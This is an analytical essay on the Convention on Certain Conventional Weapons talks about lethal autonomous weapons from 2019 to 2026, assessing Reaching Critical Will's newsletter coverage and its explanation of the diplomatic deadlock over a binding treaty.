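In the second week of August, delegates went through Pecsteen's draft recommendations. He had revived, almost word for word, the warning about gender and racial bias in data sets that disappeared from the 2019 report, and added that such bias affected compliance with international law. Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, recorded who took which side:

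| Position on the Chair's text | States, in Acheson's account |
|---|---|
| Supported it | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland, Venezuela |
| Opposed it | India, Russia, United States |
| Saw possible concerns but wanted more study | Australia, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom |

The Red Cross and the campaign also supported the text. Acheson called the resistance a "classic denialist strategy", meant to stall while the countries developing these weapons continued their work.

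There is some evidence for this. Researchers had already documented bias in policing and biometric software, and according to the newsletter, nobody had objected to almost the same sentence in 2019. France, which was not an ally of the campaign, complained that Russia kept asking for more information while opposing any new mechanism that could provide it. Palestine asked whether the governments that wanted more studies would stop developing the weapons until the studies were done.

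But these governments did not deny the problem when they gave their reasons. Bruun reports that Russia and the United States thought it premature to put bias into agreed recommendations, and that both accepted it as a possible subject for future work. India was far too confident in arguing that "correctly" programmed data sets could "remove any biases", but it accepted that there were biases to remove. The seven states in the last row reasonably said that the concern arose in some circumstances, since racial bias matters a great deal in a weapon that classifies people and hardly at all in one that intercepts missiles.

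Acheson extended the charge to "all the risks posed by AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). That is too broad for the United States, at least, because its delegation had proposed a fuller catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them in a statement to the September 2020 session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020). The delegation acknowledged the risks but, unlike the campaign, treated them as something for engineers and commanders to manage.

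Acheson was more persuasive in pointing out that some governments said nobody could know the weapons' risks because they did not exist yet, but spoke of their benefits as certain. Acheson's own editorials have the opposite fault of treating the harms as known, and the one in the July issue declares that "weapons cannot save lives".

### December: the Chair's draft

Pecsteen circulated a draft report on 22 November, before the GGE's last session on 2–8 December. He proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration recording progress so far and set up a new GGE in 2022 to "negotiate an instrument".

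He did not specify that the instrument should be legally binding. Acheson's *Good faith and ambition need apply* (2021) called the proposal critical because it would let states start work on an agreement to prohibit and regulate the weapons, but urged them to demand a binding one. Other delegations worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty.

Bruun, who took the draft text from Reaching Critical Will's website, describes how delegations disagreed. India, Turkey and the United States considered the declaration premature and wanted it to stay within what the group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that merely repeating the principles would ignore several years of work. Several delegations wanted a mandate that explicitly authorized negotiating a treaty, and most supported a broader mandate than before. Russia and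 a few others rejected the Chair's plan entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

On 4 December Acheson reported that most delegations had shown "significant flexibility" in the first two days. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further versions of the group's report dated 6, 7 and 8 December. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), delegates removed the substantive material on the last day, 8 December, and the final report made no recommendation on a future mandate. Pecsteen instead issued the material as a summary on his own responsibility. He wrote in the summary, quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, that "it was not possible for the group to develop and agree" on a substantive report.

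### The Sixth Review Conference

The Review Conference opened on 13 December without agreed recommendations to work from. Acheson reported that on the first day campaigners handed its president, Yann Hwang of France, a petition with more than 17,000 signatures calling for new law.

The parties divided the work between two committees. Main Committee I discussed other weapons and most of the final declaration, and some of the volume's clearest evidence of obstruction comes from its meetings. Panama had proposed a paragraph on the perspectives of women, men, boys and girls and on women's full participation in decisions. Acheson (2021), in *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity*, reports that Panama accepted a weaker version from Russia about the "balanced involvement of women and men" in meetings. A few hours later Russia called the whole paragraph superfluous and asked to delete it,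 and Ireland asked the Chair whether this meant Russia was deleting its own proposal.

Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons, produced a draft mandate after private negotiations. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) printed it in full on 16 December. Under the draft, the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols, and "other options related to the normative and operational framework". It would build on its earlier conclusions and bring in legal, military and technological expertise.

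Acheson reported that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the draft's lack of ambition and said it would accept the text only as a compromise. Austria warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion, and was not convinced that something was better than nothing. Palestine said that postponing action was not neutral, because it gave developers time to continue before any rules existed. Palestine and Sierra Leone expected armies to test and use the weapons mostly in the global south. The United States responded to the delegations' disappointment by saying that it was not the same as failure.

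Acheson cautioned that "anything could still happen" on the last day, and the committee revised its report once more on 17 December. But the core of the mandate survived. The passage quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* matches the newsletter's draft almost word for word. The parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022, half as many as it held in 2021.

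| Text | What the GGE would do |
|---|---|
| 2019 mandate | Make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of a framework |
| Chair's draft, November 2021 | "Negotiate an instrument" |
| Draft of 16 December and mandate adopted on 17 December | "Consider proposals" and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |

Treaty supporters did not get the words "negotiate" or "instrument" in the agreed text, but they did get the reference to existing protocols. Those protocols are all legally binding, so supporters could use the reference to justify proposing another. Russia did not get the plain renewal it had asked for. Stop Killer Robots fairly called the result "ambiguous".

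The 16 December issue seems to have been the last of volume 9. The next issue on Reaching Critical Will's list opened volume 10 on 6 March 2022. Because there seems to be no closing issue, readers need the campaign's statement or the UN's final document, published in April 2022, to learn the outcome of the conference.

### Who blocked it?

Observers agreed that a minority had prevented negotiations, but they did not name the same countries. In a 20 December release, Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed "major military powers". Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* says that Russia and unnamed "other opponents" prevented the GGE from submitting a report. SIPRI's researchers give several lists of states, grouped by what they opposed.

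| Source | What the states opposed or blocked | States |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, after the GGE | Any progress towards regulation | India, Russia, United Kingdom and United States, among others |
| Stop Killer Robots, after the Review Conference | A legal response | Russia and United States, among others |
| Human Rights Watch | A new treaty | "Major military powers" |
| Arms Control Association | The GGE's report | Russia and others |
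| SIPRI, looking back | Most of the Chair's draft text | India and Cuba in particular |
| Bruun | The Chair's plan as a whole | Russia and a few others |
| Bruun | Early regulation, in varying degrees | Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |

The campaign's two lists give only examples, so the absence of India and the United Kingdom from the second does not mean they had changed their minds. The campaign also groups Russia with the United States, but the American delegation spent 2021 promoting a code of conduct, while Russia opposed any new norms and would accept at most a non-binding manual or a compendium of existing law.

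Cuba's role is harder to explain because it had called for a binding prohibition since at least 2017. During the Review Conference, it warned that failure to act would lead to a situation like the one with nuclear weapons. Yet if SIPRI is right, Cuba was one of the two delegations that did most to strip the Chair's draft. Cuba may have found the text too weak, while India found it too strong. In either case, Acheson's explanation in the 14 December issue, that "a handful of militarised states" had caused the GGE's failure, would leave out Cuba's role.

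## Does its explanation of the deadlock hold?

Acheson explained the deadlock in much the same way throughout these volumes, most fully after the August 2019 session in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019). Acheson argued there that most states want new limits on these weapons, that the consensus rule lets any one state block those limits, and that the objectors stall because they are developing the weapons. Acheson added that the people who run the meetings favour military powers, and concluded that willing states should negotiate elsewhere, as they had on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, is a good test of this explanation.

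### The next attempt, 2022 to 2026

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more definite task than in 2021. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The task left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024, drafted the elements in a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

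Laura Varella, who coordinates Reaching Critical Will, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) that by the end of the March 2026 session, over 70 states supported negotiating from the text. Her article also called on states to launch treaty negotiations at the Review Conference. According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE adopted its final report, with the elements, by consensus on 4 September.

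States then proposed different next steps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, suggested 15 days of meetings in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

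The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. On the last night, delegates negotiated the mandate behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the successive drafts:

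| Time | What the GGE would do |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on a "protocol", then on an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then on one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 02:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 03:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

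Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the main point to AFP, saying that some countries objected to "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

The final document gives the GGE ten days of meetings a year, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The group must report in 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt its text as a binding protocol. In a statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

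### Do most states want a treaty?

Most states now favour a binding agreement, though the evidence was thinner in August 2021, when Acheson could list only 23 by name. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, just over half of the 128. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published a larger count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These are an advocate's figures, but AFP also reported that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement.

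UN General Assembly votes show support from more countries, but they are weaker evidence that those countries want a binding treaty. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in its disarmament committee to urge CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument, with 5 against and 9 abstaining. A government can support an "instrument", the word the 42-state declaration also used, and still want it to be non-binding.

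The majority also agrees less on what a treaty should contain. The GGE's elements describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command and control, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross objected in a working paper that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and failed to agree on what to prohibit. The Red Cross named two missing bans, one on weapons that target people and one on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

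In 2021, Acheson had wanted a prohibition to start with the first of these. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted it, along with references to human rights law, but told the GGE that such changes "can wait for negotiations". That was probably a sensible tactic, since several European governments had doubted in 2021 that such a restriction was legally feasible. But it meant campaigners were counting supporters of a treaty whose most important prohibition was still in dispute.

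However, an agreed text can omit proposals that most governments support. According to the Red Cross, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not get into the final version. Because every government must accept the text, it shows what the most reluctant ones will tolerate and is a poor guide to what the others would write by themselves.

### Does consensus work as a veto?

Acheson wrote that every state has "an absolute veto" over every decision, which is an accurate description of the CCW. She reported that in November 2019 only two countries publicly opposed putting incendiary weapons back on the agenda, and that was enough to keep them off it. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers, so the annual meeting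 went ahead informally. The 2026 conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure.

The United States has defended the consensus rule, and its delegation argued that a lack of consensus is not the erosion of multilateralism. The argument has some merit. States can disagree about a proposal without damaging the forum, and existing humanitarian law still applies when they fail to add to it. Consensus is also the only arrangement under which any new rules would be sure to cover the armies most likely to use these weapons, because Russia, the United States and China would all have to agree to them.

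A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the usual reason for a veto, protecting a state from obligations it never accepted, hardly applies here. If the other parties adopted a protocol by majority, the United States could stay out, as it has stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. The veto therefore mainly stops other governments from making a rule among themselves under the CCW's name.

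Acheson's account is less convincing on what consensus can produce. In 2021, India, Russia and the United States opposed a warning about biased data. Yet the elements of September 2026 ask states to take measures against bias in data and AI models, and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. Any of the three countries could have blocked this, but none did.

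Richard Moyes thought that the 2021 talks had achieved a good deal even without a negotiating mandate, and the later decisions partly support him. The GGE's task became slightly more definite each time, from elaborating "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations did less well. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the September report a sufficient basis for negotiations but complained that it did not reflect all the group's progress. In November, the words "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the mandate between 2:00 and 3:30 a.m.

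### Do the objectors stall because they are developing the weapons?

Acheson inferred this motive partly from British and American weapons plans and partly from history. Acheson wrote that the same countries had tried to prevent discussion of the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster bombs because they knew such discussion would lead to bans. This pattern is better evidence than the weapons plans, since it concerns how governments behave in negotiations. But a government that sincerely considers a weapon lawful and useful would also resist talks it expects to end in a ban.

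By March 2026 Varella had more direct evidence about the United States. The US Department of War had pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which forbid customers to use Claude, its AI model, for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Varella presented this as context for what the American delegation did a few weeks later, when it refused to accept the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The dispute suggests that the US government wanted to keep its options open, but it cannot explain the delegation's position by itself, because American delegates had been rejecting the phrase "human control" since at least 2018.

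The theory that states obstruct the talks because they are developing autonomous weapons doesn't fit the votes well. Of the six leading developers Wareham named in 2017, only Israel, Russia and the United States voted against the October 2026 resolution, and China abstained. The other two votes against came from Belarus and North Korea. Japan fits the theory even less well. Its government told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without any human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones because it thought rules would work only if countries with advanced technology took part.

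The United States also gave reasons that one can assess without knowing its motives. In a paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarised, it argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair in principle, but the proposed timetable weakens it, since it allowed three years for a first version, with a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Acheson would call that stalling, and I think most readers would agree about the timetable.

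Russia may also have had other motives. It has fought over observers' participation in meetings on many kinds of weapons, so some of its obstruction seems aimed at the forum and at campaigners generally. In November 2026 the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

### Do chairs favour military powers?

Acheson's main example comes from the August 2019 session. When Russia insisted on changing words in every paragraph of the draft conclusions, the text was put on a screen with the edits shown as tracked changes. Ireland and South Africa asked about the missing passage on social bias, but their question did not get the same attention.

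The veto can explain this striking contrast without any prejudice by the chair. A chair who needs every state's agreement has to deal with the one that may refuse. Ireland and South Africa wanted a report and were unlikely to block it over a sentence, so passing over their question carried little risk. Treating them this way would still be unfair and would reward threats, but it would follow from the consensus rule.

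Acheson's other example is harder to explain that way. In that session, some delegations objected to human control and some to national weapons reviews. The Chair kept the reviews, arguing that they had a lot of support and that delegates had discussed them thoroughly. Human control arguably had even broader support, but it disappeared early from the draft. Acheson attributed the difference to a preference for western positions, since the emphasis on reviews came mostly from western European states. This is one observer's account of one session, and the objectors to human control included the United States and Russia, so the objectors' power may have mattered more than a preference for western positions.

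The charge of favouritism does not fit later chairs. Pecsteen proposed a mandate to negotiate in 2021, and Schialer proposed a protocol with a deadline in 2026. Both proposals matched or came close to what treaty supporters wanted, but the conferences still adopted weaker mandates. Favouritism may have shaped particular texts, but the deadlock persisted without it.

### Should willing states leave the CCW?

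Acheson's nearest precedent in 2019 was the effort to limit explosive weapons in towns and cities. Some states, including the United States, did not want the subject in the CCW, so Austria and Ireland started a process outside it. More than 80 states, among them the United States, endorsed the resulting declaration in Dublin in November 2022. But the declaration is not legally binding, and campaigners had already rejected a non-binding result for autonomous weapons. The episode shows that a sceptical military power may join an agreement made outside the CCW, at least when the agreement creates no new legal duties.

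The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are closer to what campaigners want, but the main military powers have mostly stayed out of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those powers would not restrict their weapons. 日本時事新聞 argued that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

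The newsletter's answer was that a widely supported ban stigmatizes a weapon, so that even governments outside the treaty hesitate to use it. Landmines offer some support for this, since the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but barely used antipersonnel mines for three decades after 1991. But stigma can weaken when governments feel threatened. The United States supplied antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the treaty because of Russian threats.

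It may also work less well on autonomy. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with the successful ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that its strategy was unlikely to succeed because it followed the earlier campaigns too closely and did not suit the new problem. An investigator can photograph a landmine in a field, but autonomy is a way of operating, and the same drone may attack under a pilot's control one day and by itself the next. An outsider who sees only the wreckage often can't tell whether a pilot was in control, which makes it hard to establish a violation and shame the government responsible.

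A separate treaty would still bind the states that joined, define what they consider unacceptable and perhaps influence arms sales. It would also let supporters agree on the prohibitions that keep being dropped for lack of consensus. In March 2026 In den Bosch told Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. After the November decision Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to act elsewhere, and Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for the same thing in its headline.

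It is uncertain how many governments would join a process outside the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and the campaign's larger counts do not show how many would go ahead without Russia and the United States. Governments would not have to choose one forum, since the sponsors of the explosive weapons process continued to attend the CCW during that process. The GGE is due to meet again on 1 March 2027.
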